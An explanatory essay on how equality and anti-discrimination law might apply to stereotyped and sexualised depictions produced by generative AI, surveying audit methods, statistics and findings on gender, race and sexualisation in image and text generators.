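# Substantive equality law and stereotyped depictions generated by AI

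## Equality law and generated depictions: the basic concepts

Equality law, also known as anti-discrimination law, forbids employers, lenders, landlords and others from disadvantaging people because of a protected ground, such as sex or ethnic origin. Legislatures wrote most of it with decisions about jobs, credit, housing and services in mind, and the typical claimant was refused something they applied for. Generative AI systems mostly produce text and pictures on request rather than make such decisions. Researchers have found that this output often shows men and women in stereotyped roles and sexualises women. It is unsettled how far rules written for decisions apply to depictions.

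### One prompt, many pictures

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of pictures and text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document of September 2026, lists publicly available internet material among the sources. In training, the model learns which visual features tend to go with which words. A user then types a request, called a prompt, which specifies only part of the picture. For example, "a doctor" leaves open the doctor's sex and the colour of the walls. The model fills in the rest partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the learned patterns and any later adjustments by the developer. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture each time. Each prompt has a distribution of possible pictures, and a bias in that distribution may be visible only to someone who collects many of the pictures.

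An audit sends a fixed set of prompts to a model many times and measures patterns in the outputs. The repetition is necessary because a model's output varies from run to run, so a few pictures cannot characterise it. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four plain prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on two commercial image generators.

### An invented example

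In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company runs a public image generator. A tester asks it 100 times for "a chief executive", and 8 of the pictures show a woman. She asks 100 times for "a nurse", and 97 show a woman. She also finds that, in the generator's pictures of people at work, revealing clothing appears in 30% of those of women and 4% of those of men, though the generator has not refused any user's request.

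Suppose that women make up 8% of the chief executives the generator depicts in the long run. A user who asks for three pictures will then get three men about 78% of the time (0.92³). The user can conclude very little from this result, since a generator with an even split would also produce three men one time in eight. A set of 100 pictures with only 8 women would be much stronger evidence, because the chance that an evenly split generator would show 8 women or fewer is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

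The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) scored gender balance in two ways. The first was Shannon entropy, which for two classes is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p is the share of women. It is 0 when every picture shows the same sex and 1 at an even split. The invented generator would score about 0.40 for chief executives and 0.19 for nurses. The second measure, which is much easier to pass, was the proportion of prompts that gave more than one sex over 20 tries. A set of 20 pictures of chief executives would include at least one woman about 81% of the time, so the prompt would usually count as varied even though 92 pictures in every 100 show men.

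Neither score establishes that 8 women is the wrong number. That judgment requires a baseline distribution to compare the outputs with, and people disagree about which to use. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) ask whether image search results for "CEO" should match the share of Fortune 500 companies run by women, which was 5% in 2018. The invented generator's output is 42 women short of an even split but three above the 2018 figure. Suresh and Guttag would leave the decision to the people with a stake in it, including those affected, who might reasonably depart from the data even where the data describe the world perfectly.

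### Allocative and representational harm

*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguished "allocative" from "representational" harms in machine learning. Crawford presented the distinction to a wider audience that year in a keynote at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds a good or an opportunity, such as a job or a loan. It causes representational harm when it portrays members of a group in a stereotyped, demeaning or sexualised way, or leaves them out. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes Crawford as saying that representational harm can happen "regardless of whether resources are being withheld".

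One case can involve both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that disproportionately displays advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for an African American name. If a lender sees the advertisements and turns the applicant down, the harm is allocative. If nobody acts on them, the engine has still spread a racial stereotype, which is representational harm. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford's keynote went further and placed biases that cause representational harm at the root of all allocative harm. If she is right, a law that applies only after someone has been refused intervenes late. But it is hard to defend the claim that all allocative harm has this root. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) borrow a counterexample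 from the political theorist Nancy Fraser. When a company moves production elsewhere and lays people off, market pressure may explain the loss without anyone having thought less of the workers.

Engelmann and Susser also note that some representational harms exist only in the aggregate. One picture of a man in a suit wrongs nobody, so any harm comes from the 92 taken together. A single picture can also be demeaning by itself, as when a system labels a photograph of a Black person as an animal. The revealing clothing in the invented example may involve both kinds of harm, since one such picture can degrade, while the gap between 30% and 4% appears only when the pictures are counted.

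Engelmann and Susser judge a depiction by whether it lowers a group's standing so that its members can no longer deal with others as peers, not by whether it is accurate. Older image searches for "doctor" and "nurse" returned mostly men and mostly women respectively, roughly in line with the American workforce, but an accurate picture of a hierarchy can still help to keep it in place. On their view, then, the fact that most nurses are women does not show that a generator is right to depict them that way. An inaccurate picture is also no injustice under this test if it lowers nobody's standing.

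Most work on fair machine learning understands equality as the fair distribution of benefits, above all of opportunities. Kong (2025) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that this understanding cannot explain what is wrong with a stereotyped picture, because the picture leaves nobody with fewer benefits. For Kong, the wrong lies in ranking one group above another. Some theorists would respond that respect and status are also goods to be distributed. The reply, which goes back to the philosopher Iris Marion Young, is that respect is a relation between people and cannot be divided into portions. This reply seems right for the nurse and the chief executive, because it is difficult to say how much of which good the generator should give women, but fairly easy to say what its pictures suggest about who leads and who assists.

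Representational harm is harder to prove. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) surveys existing definitions and argues that most describe behavioural evidence of the harm, such as derogatory language or incitement to hatred, instead of the harm itself. These definitions treat people as if they would believe any negative association they saw often enough, although people reason about what they see and weigh it against their own experience. The definitions also leave it unclear whether a skewed output causes an inequality or only reflects one. Chien and Danks propose locating the harm in changes of belief, attention or feeling that can go on to injure someone. In their example, an algorithm marks a borrower as a credit risk, but she gets the loan anyway. She has lost no money, but she may now think less of herself.

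Kong holds nearly the opposite view, that a model causes representational harm if it stereotypes or demeans a group. On this view, the tester's counts are enough to establish harm. Chien and Danks treat the counts as a reason to study the people who saw the pictures, perhaps with existing psychological questionnaires on social anxiety and similar matters. They concede that surveying users at scale is often impractical and that behaviour may have to serve as a proxy. Someone considering a lawsuit could obtain counts easily, but the counts would be open to Chien and Danks's objection. Evidence that the pictures changed viewers' minds would meet that objection, but an ordinary audit does not collect it.

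### The legal categories

Lawyers work with older categories, and an ordinary parcel depot is enough to illustrate them.

Formal equality is the view that equality means treating like cases alike. A depot meets this standard if it gives every applicant the same driving test and pays every driver the same rate.

Substantive equality is the view that the law should look at actual disadvantage, stigma and social structure, and not only at equal treatment. Suppose a depot tells all its drivers their shifts the evening before. It treats them equally, but drivers who look after small children, most of them women, cannot work at such short notice, so they leave. Accounts of substantive equality differ in what they include. The legal scholar Sandra Fredman's account has four dimensions.

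Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected ground. A depot manager discriminates directly if he rejects the woman with the best test score because he wants a man on the night shift. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and US law generally requires proof of intent, whereas European law does not require a hostile motive.

Disparate impact is the US doctrine against neutral practices that burden a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. For example, a depot that hires only drivers above a certain height excludes far more women than men, and habit would not be a sufficient justification for the rule.

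Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart, covers a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A standard example is a rule that only full-time staff may become team leaders, when most part-timers are women.

In EU equality law, harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected ground that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. If men at a depot cover the sorting room with nude calendars and comment on a female colleague's body, they are harassing her, even if she keeps her job, pay and shifts. She does not have to show that they treated a man better.

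These prohibitions apply only within a statute's material scope, meaning the areas of life it covers, such as employment or the supply of goods and services.

### The question

Each breach at the depot affects a real person: an applicant whom the manager turned away, a part-timer who cannot be promoted, or a woman who has to sort parcels under the calendars. But the women in the generator's pictures do not exist, so they cannot complain. The user who typed "a chief executive" and got a row of men might want to complain, as might a woman who runs a company or a girl who comes across the nurse pictures in a school presentation. An association or a public equality body might wish to act for women in general, using the tester's counts as evidence. It is also unclear whom they should complain about, because the provider, which develops the model and puts it on the market, is often a different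 organisation from the deployer, which uses the model in its own product or work. Is there a wrong here under equality law, and who could complain of it?

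## What audits find about gender roles in generated images and text

The tester in the invented example typed two prompts and counted the women. Researchers audit real generators in much the same way, but they examine thousands of outputs and make more choices in the process. They disagree about which sex appears more often, and some recent models depict far more women than men.

### How an audit works

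In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. Following a typical design, they put each of 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, into five prompts that do not mention sex, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". They used several phrasings because a small change of wording can change who appears.

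Each version produced 20 pictures per prompt, which makes 100 per occupation and 8,000 in total. The number of pictures limits how precise the result can be. If a share p comes from n independent pictures, its 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n),

or 9.8 percentage points when p is 0.5 and n is 100. So if 45 of 100 pictures of teachers show men, the generator may well be even-handed about teachers. Sixteen of the 80 combinations of occupation and version fell within this margin of an even split.

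Auditors then have to decide whether each picture shows a man or a woman. Doing this by hand for 8,000 pictures takes a long time, so most auditors use software. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program that classifies every face as "man" or "woman". Other auditors ask a general-purpose AI model that accepts images.

The next choice is the baseline. Gupta and Brown used two. The first is an even split:

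skew = |m − 50|,

where m is the percentage of pictures that show men. The second is the actual workforce:

gap = f − w,

where f is the percentage of pictures that show women and w is the percentage of women in that occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The first formula assumes that men and women should appear equally often in every occupation, regardless of who does the work. It also ignores direction, so 80% men and 80% women both score 30. The second assumes that the prompt refers to a typical American worker and that a faithful copy of the current workforce is unbiased. It also needs a matching entry in the statistics, which is hard to find for vague words. A "cleaner" could be a janitor (about 29% are women) or a housekeeping cleaner (about 89%), so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%.

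The same images can show too many women by one baseline and too few by the other. In the oldest version, SD 1.5, 65% of the nurses were women, which is 15 points above an even split and 22 points below the 87% in the American workforce. Adjusting the generator to bring it closer to one baseline would move it further from the other, so anyone making that adjustment would have to choose between them, as would a court.

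The last step is a statistical test, which gives the probability that a generator matching the baseline would produce a result at least this far from it. For an even split, this is the calculation from the invented example. To compare two generators, auditors commonly use a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if both generators had the same distribution. Auditors who run many tests need to correct for the number of tests, because one in twenty will pass the usual threshold by chance even if there is no real difference. Gupta and Brown ran ten tests, and nine still passed after the correction. Passing does not mean a difference is large, because with thousands of pictures even a gap of two or three points can pass.

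### Labelling errors

Suppose that the true share of men is m, that the labeller mistakes a fraction a of the women for men, and that it mistakes a fraction b of the men for women. The audit will then report a share of

m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a.

One of the two researchers checked 50 of the pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. This check is small, but it is enough to support the main result. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of all the pictures as men. If only half the pictures showed men, and DeepFace labelled all of those correctly, it would have had to mislabel 53% of the women as men to reach that figure.

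Small labelling errors distort an audit's results most when nearly all the people depicted are of one sex. If 2% of a generator's firefighters are women and the labeller gets 4% of each sex wrong, the audit will report almost 6%, nearly three times the true figure. Findings such as "97% to 100% of programmers are men" are therefore less exact than they look, although they still show a clear imbalance.

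A person in a generated picture has no gender identity, so labels record only how a viewer would probably perceive the figure. DeepFace labels every face as male or female, even an androgynous one, so it cannot label anyone non-binary. Every image audit of gender described below has this limitation. Text gives auditors more evidence, because a story can use "they" or describe a character as non-binary.

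### Who appears in generated pictures

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), which became a model for later audits, Bianchi and colleagues gave image generators short prompts about occupations and personal traits. The pictures exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, and explicitly asking for a picture that went against the stereotype had only a limited effect.

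Gupta and Brown asked whether newer versions do better. Women make up about half of the workforce when their 20 occupations count equally, so on average both baselines call for roughly 50% men. All four versions produced far more:

| Version | Pictures showing men | Mean skew from an even split | Mean gap from workforce share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
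| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

(The paper's abstract puts the average gap at 20 to 46 points, but the upper figure covers only the historically female occupations.)

The newest version, SD 3 Medium, generated more women than the oldest, SD 1.5, and came closer to the actual workforce, but its average deviation from an even gender split was no smaller. The paper's figures suggest that this is because the additional women appeared in jobs such as teaching and social work. The share of men fell from about 60% to 45% in historically female occupations but went from about 94% to 95% in historically male ones, and pilots became 98% male. A developer could truthfully advertise this as better representation of women, even though the model's depiction of engineers and firefighters had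 not changed.

Unlike the invented generator, which drew almost only female nurses, these real ones showed men in 57.6% of the pictures of historically female occupations across all four versions. At least 52% of the hair stylists were men in every version, although 92% of American hair stylists are women. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce but were between 1% and 18% of those in the pictures. The pattern looks more like a general male default with stereotypes on top than like exaggerated occupational stereotypes alone, which would have made nearly all the hair stylists women.

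Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing. The standard deviation of the male share across the five prompts rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. This finding is weaker than the others because each phrasing had only 20 pictures per occupation. If a generator produced men 80% of the time regardless of phrasing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points.

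None of the four versions is recent, and the researchers lacked the hardware to run Stable Diffusion 3.5 or later. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, generating 20 images for each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of the programmers and 100% of the construction workers, but samples this small have a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points.

Balestri's audit tested newer commercial systems with plain prompts that mention no occupation. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6%. Pooling the two results gives 61.5% women, which might suggest that commercial generators are only mildly skewed.

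How often the OpenAI model drew men depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Men appeared in 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone", although most English speakers would treat these phrases as near-synonyms. Gemini drew at least 86% women for every phrase. With 400 pictures per phrase and model, chance cannot explain differences of this size. An auditor who had tested only "someone" would have reported that both companies' models favour women.

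### How men and women appear

All these audits count the women and men depicted, which can't reveal bias when the prompt specifies the person's sex. For example, a teacher who wants to avoid a stereotype may ask for a woman engineer, and the generator will draw one. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured what else changes when the prompt says "woman" instead of "man".

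The study used four openly available image generators and 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women) to hairdressers (92.1%). An image generator starts from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed. The researchers generated a man and a woman in the same occupation from the same seed, so that only one word of the prompt differed. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then described each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze, clothing and objects, with instructions never to mention or infer gender. The researchers grouped its phrases into between 533 and 599 visual concepts per generator, such as "looking at camera". They fixed this list before comparing the sexes so that they could not select concepts for showing a gap. Gemini then checked the pictures for each concept, answering yes (1) or no (0).

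For a given occupation and concept, the gap is the average over all seeds of

(answer for the woman) − (answer for the man).

Some of that gap may have nothing to do with work, since a generator may draw women smiling in any setting. The researchers therefore isolated the job's effect by measuring the same gap in plain portraits with no occupation and subtracting it.

All four generators showed women doing the job less often than men, and idle or posing more often. They gave men the tools, such as the hose, the mop and the gavel, as well as watches and glasses that the prompts had not requested. The differences in posture and activity appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, not in plain portraits. They tended to be larger in occupations with a smaller share of women, and this relationship was statistically significant in three of the four generators. One generator, PixArt-Σ, showed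 the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations, including some that women dominate.

Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average difference ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the four generators. In three of them, the gap grew with the occupation's pay, so it was largest for lawyers, doctors and executives.

The direction of these gaps is more certain than their size. When a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled 800 of the pictures, every main gap ran in the same direction as before. But the gap in "performing a task" was 6 percentage points with Gemini's labels and 19 with Claude's. No human labelled any pictures, and the audit did not cover commercial generators. The worst occupations also differed among the four generators, so a result for one generator is weak evidence about another.

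If a user asks for a woman firefighter and receives a woman smiling beside a fire engine, the image matches the literal prompt. Any complaint would have to compare that image with the one a request for a male firefighter would have produced, which ordinary users never see.

### Racial disparities measured through proxies

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used a technique from American discrimination cases. Courts and agencies often lack direct evidence of racial bias, so they have long looked at features that correlate with race, such as a surname or a neighbourhood. The researchers wrote 150 prompts based on three such proxies, for example "a person from Baltimore", "a person with the last name Charles" and "a person who works as a software developer". They generated 100 pictures per prompt on each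 of three models and compared the racial mix of the people shown with census figures for that place, name or job.

Their measure is total variation distance. If P(x) is the share of pictures in racial category x and Q(x) is the census share, then

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The result is the fraction of pictures that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. It averaged 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

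A single score for distance from census figures can hide differences between models. Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell have almost the same score, but Imagen underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share exceeds 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census partly because it depicted many Asian people, for instance as chief executives, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones. A school that wanted variety might therefore prefer Stable Diffusion despite its score. Mucher and colleagues leave the decision about which distribution is fair to the institution buying the system.

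Labelling is harder here than for gender. Kappa measures agreement between labellers, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two human labellers reached a kappa of 0.786 with each other and averaged 0.715 with the AI model that labelled the full set. For the Hispanic category, agreement fell to 0.463, so the results for that group deserve little weight.

### Stories, biographies and essays

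Researchers found gender stereotypes in model-written fiction well before the current systems were released. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, cites Lucy and Bamman's finding that GPT-3's stories described female characters mainly by their looks and linked male characters with power. UNESCO's *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024) tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and reported that one of them placed women in domestic roles four times as often as men.

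The largest study of open-ended stories is *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 500,000 texts from five models in late 2023, using 100 prompts about school, work and relationships in the United States. Half of the prompts included a dominant and a subordinate character, such as "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need", and the rest were neutral about power. None specified race or gender. The researchers inferred characters' gender from pronouns and titles, and their race from first names, using the races that Florida voters with those names had reported.

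They measured omission with the neutral prompts:

representation ratio = (share of characters from a group) ÷ (share of that group in the population).

A value below 1 means that the group appears too rarely. For subordination they used the other prompts:

subordination ratio = (group's share of subordinate characters) ÷ (group's share of dominant characters).

Here a value above 1 means that the group appears more often as the patient than as the doctor. The first ratio uses the census as its baseline. The second compares two roles within the same stories, so it needs no outside baseline.

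Women passed the first test, with a representation ratio of about 1.07, but the results of the second were mixed. Female characters were more often the star student than the struggling one in school stories, but they were more often subordinate in workplace stories. Across the five models, workplace characters named John were dominant 9,659 times and subordinate 2,872 times. The counts were 6,822 and 5,193 for Sarah, and 333 and 4,087 for Maria. Race and gender evidently work together here, and an audit of gender alone would hide the difference between Sarah and Maria by averaging their results.

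Some of the study's striking figures have very small denominators. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 portrayed Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. A second star student called Juan would have halved the ratio. The direction of the disparity is clear, but the estimate of "thousands of times more likely" is unstable.

Non-binary characters made up less than 0.5% of characters in every model's output except that of ChatGPT 3.5, where they reached 3.9% in school stories. Their overall representation ratio was 0.10.

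In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined who appears in generated text separately from how they are portrayed. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and character profiles in 63 occupations, without specifying gender, and labelled each text by counting gendered pronouns and titles. On average women outnumbered men, even in most male-dominated occupations, though not in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. Women also exceeded their real share in occupations they already dominate, which is a distortion whether the baseline is an even split or the actual workforce.

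To compare the wording, Mickel and colleagues extracted the words that distinguished women's biographies from men's within the same occupation. They then generated a second set of biographies in which the prompt did specify a woman or a man, and extracted the distinguishing words from those. Software can represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. For two sets of words A and B, the researchers computed

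d(A, B) = the average, over the words in A, of the distance to the nearest word in B.

The bias score for a set of words S is d(S, women's words) − d(S, men's words), where the comparison words come from the second set. A negative score means S is closer to the words the model uses when asked for a woman than to those it uses when asked for a man. Biographies that happened to be about women scored negative and those about men scored positive, and the difference was statistically significant for every model. On average, the resemblance grew stronger from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini.

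The word associations mostly followed familiar stereotypes. Words about care, empathy and physical appearance appeared more with women, and each sex was associated with different sports. Words about family were an exception and appeared more with men. The researchers also object to words such as "resilience" because they think these words shift responsibility for inequality onto the people who suffer from it. That objection depends on a contested political theory, but the finding about appearance does not. If a model writes about more women and describes them in the same stereotyped way, the total amount of stereotyped text about women increases.

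Audits from 2026 extend these results to newer models and other kinds of text. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each and found broadly similar links between gender and occupation across the models, but with widely varying severity. The invented non-binary people had the narrowest range of jobs, mostly in creative work and design. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote from prompts differing only in whether the story was for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons emphasised agency (action and achievement) more and communion (warmth and concern for others) less.

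*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found that when a model with neutral instructions wrote career essays about men and women, it gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of each group and almost never suggested a stereotypically female occupation to anyone. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the auditor looks for different treatment of men and women or for a default toward stereotypically male occupations.

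### Where the results conflict

Image audits find that Stable Diffusion and GPT Image 1.5 skew male, while Gemini Flash 2.5 Image skews heavily female. Text audits also report different skews. Mickel and colleagues found more women than men in GPT-3.5's biographies, whereas *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a modest male skew in 360 job narratives by the same model family. These two text findings may not conflict, because the male skew could be due to chance. The study counted 172 female protagonists. If the other 188 were all male, a generator equally likely to choose either gender would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time.

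Language may account for some of the rest, since most of these audits used English prompts. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating Media in Local Languages* (2026) found, according to its title, a male skew in media generated in local languages. The title also suggests that a model's answers to questions about gender can differ from how it represents gender when not asked about it.

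Several researchers suspect that developers have over-corrected. Balestri suggests that Google may have tried to offset male-dominated training data and gone too far, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its training data. Mickel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the rise in female biographies and believe, based on personal communication, that developers already knew about it. They also note that Google apologised after Gemini was asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father and generated people who looked Black, Asian or Indigenous.

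Some indirect evidence supports the idea. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that most of 284 occupations appeared mainly with men in a dataset used to teach models to follow instructions. If training data generally lean that way, a model that writes mostly about women has probably been adjusted. But none of these researchers could inspect how the commercial models were trained, and the evidence does not show who made any adjustment or why. OpenAI's own products differ, with more women in GPT-4o-mini's biographies and more men in GPT Image 1.5's pictures.

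Audits conflict much less about how each sex is portrayed. Mickel and colleagues found stereotyped wording in models that favoured women, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that all four of their generators showed women posing. Developers seem to find it easier to change the numbers of women and men than to change how they are portrayed.

### What neutral prompts leave out

The designer of an audit chooses how much weight each prompt gets. Gupta and Brown counted pilots and nurses equally, but their data don't show how often people ask for either. To estimate how many stereotyped pictures the public receives, a researcher would need records of real requests, which the companies hold. Mickel and colleagues believe that most users do not specify gender, which is plausible, but they offer no usage data to support this.

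Real users also add details, reject the first picture and choose among several, all of which auditors deliberately avoid. Many Stable Diffusion users add a list of things to exclude, and Gupta and Brown note that this can change who appears. A deployer may add its own instructions before a request reaches the model, so an audit of the model alone can give inaccurate results for the product. Results also go out of date. Balestri tested the versions available in January 2026, and OpenAI had published the safety document for a newer image system by September.

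Some of these gaps lead audits to understate the problem rather than exaggerate it. A parent who asks for a bedtime story will often mention a son or a daughter, and someone making a recruitment poster may well ask for a woman engineer. An audit that prompts only for "a person" or "an engineer" would miss both requests, yet the bedtime stories and the posing women show that stereotypes also appear when a prompt specifies gender.

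## What audits find about sexualised depiction

The invented generator showed 30% of working women in revealing clothes, against 4% of working men. An auditor measuring this in a real generator has to decide what counts as sexualised, which is harder than deciding whether a picture shows a man or a woman. Clothing alone is not a reliable test, because a woman with bare shoulders may simply be at a swimming pool, and a fully dressed woman can be posed like a model in a men's magazine.

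### Classifiers, raters and association tests

Many audits use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a picture is to be explicit, or "not safe for work" (NSFW). Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used one that sorts pictures into neutral, low, medium and high, and they counted everything except neutral as NSFW. They also computed

skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair),

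where each term is an area in pixels. This ratio can pick up a missing jacket that would not trigger the classifier. It ignores pose and gaze, though, and it gives a runner in shorts the same score as a pin-up showing as much skin. Long hair lowers the score, because hair counts only in the denominator.

Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as explicit or harmless, so they can reproduce the labellers' views about women's bodies. For a *Guardian* investigation in 2023, the journalist Gianluca Mauro photographed himself bare-chested, and a Microsoft tool gave the picture a "raciness" score of 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered more of him, the score rose to 97%.

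A classifier that wrongly flags harmless pictures of women more often than those of men can make an audit report a gap between the sexes where none exists. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures of each sex are explicit and the classifier catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 15% of the harmless pictures of women and 5% of those of men, the audit will report that 23.5% of the pictures of women are explicit and 14.5% of those of men.

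Human raters can take pose and context into account, but they disagree with one another, and their answers depend on who they are.

Association tests examine the model instead of its pictures. An image-text model such as CLIP, which many generators use to interpret prompts, turns every picture and every phrase into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how closely the model associates them. For a picture w and two sets of phrases A and B, the tester computes

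s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b),

with a running over A and b over B. She then compares two sets of pictures, X and Y:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over all the pictures).

Wolfe and colleagues (2023) used such tests to look for sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body without a mind. They found that CLIP models associated emotions more strongly with fully clothed women than with partly clothed women. For anger, the effect was large by the usual conventions (d above 0.8). An association test measures a model's numerical representations rather than the pictures people see. It can at most explain why a generator's pictures are sexualised, and someone still has to check the pictures themselves.

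### Early findings

Sexualised output became a public issue in late 2022 through Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into avatars. Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, received 100 avatars of herself. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. The app depicted her male colleagues as astronauts and inventors. A white female colleague got far fewer sexualised avatars than Heikkilä, who has Asian heritage. These are a few people's experiences with one app, but researchers soon found similar patterns in larger samples.

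Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries, generated 50 images per prompt, and scored them with a classifier. The average score in the classifier's "sexy" category was 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia and 0.62 for Mexico, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom. Images from prompts for men averaged 0.04. Ghosh's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (2026), reprints these results.

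The study's evidence of sexualisation is much stronger for Latin American women than for women of colour in general, the group named in its title. Women from Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) scored slightly below British women. The scores are safer to treat as a ranking than as exact values, because Colombia's averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to 1.24, which should be impossible if they are probabilities of mutually exclusive categories.

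Two known errors have the opposite effect, lowering the count of sexualised pictures. Wolfe and colleagues had found that this classifier missed pictures that human annotators considered sexualised. Stable Diffusion's own filter had replaced 17 of the 150 pictures of Colombian, Venezuelan and Peruvian women with black squares, so the most explicit pictures probably never reached the classifier.

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, showed such pictures to 14 users of Stable Diffusion, most of whom saw people of their own nationality. A Venezuelan woman, who found 8 black squares among her 50 pictures, was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes. She objected that women in Venezuela obviously don't walk around undressed. A Mexican participant thought her set was still sexualised "even after the censoring". There were too few interviews to show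 how common these reactions are, but they are direct evidence that the pictures upset someone they were meant to represent.

Researchers have paid less attention to non-binary and transgender people. Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, found that image generators depicted some non-cisgender identities as less human and more sexualised. In Ghosh's results, "person of nonbinary gender" scored 0.10, above men but well below the 0.26 for "woman". The effect may therefore depend on which identity the prompt names and the wording it uses.

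The dissertation did not repeat the classifier test on a newer generator, so its date does not show whether Latin American women fare better in current systems.

### Descriptions of beauty and ugliness

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, relied on human raters. They wrote 1,496 prompts that combined "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" with a description of the person's looks, which could be positive ("a straight nose"), negative ("a hooked nose") or neutral ("narrow lips"). They gave each prompt to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, both as written and after a language model had expanded it. This produced 5,984 pictures.

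The researchers recruited 60 social media users in the UK, all women or non-binary people aged 18 to 35. Each of 1,200 pictures received ratings from three of them, on a six-point scale from safe to NSFW. The abstract puts explicit content at 22%, but this is the share of ratings from 4 to 6, so it includes pictures that a rater found only fairly sexualised. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for skin tone. The raters also saw the prompt above each picture, which may have influenced their ratings.

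F-Lite's developers trained it only on pictures labelled safe for work, yet its NSFW ratings did not differ significantly from Stable Diffusion's. Adding a language model to the process made no significant difference either.

Dinkar and colleagues report that prompts describing people negatively consistently produced images with higher NSFW ratings than prompts describing them as beautiful, regardless of gender. In their view, the generators objectify features outside a Western ideal of beauty.

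In the researchers' reading of the detailed comparisons, negative descriptions scored 0.44 points higher than neutral ones for men and 0.47 points higher for women, but there was practically no difference for non-binary people. Positive descriptions of men scored about as high as negative ones.

It is also unclear whether negative descriptions of men and women drew higher or lower NSFW ratings than neutral ones. The paper reports higher ratings, but it reads the table as if the second group's average had been subtracted from the first's, and the statistics software the researchers used normally does the reverse. Unless they switched the signs, negative descriptions drew lower ratings. The result needs to be checked against the original ratings before anyone relies on it.

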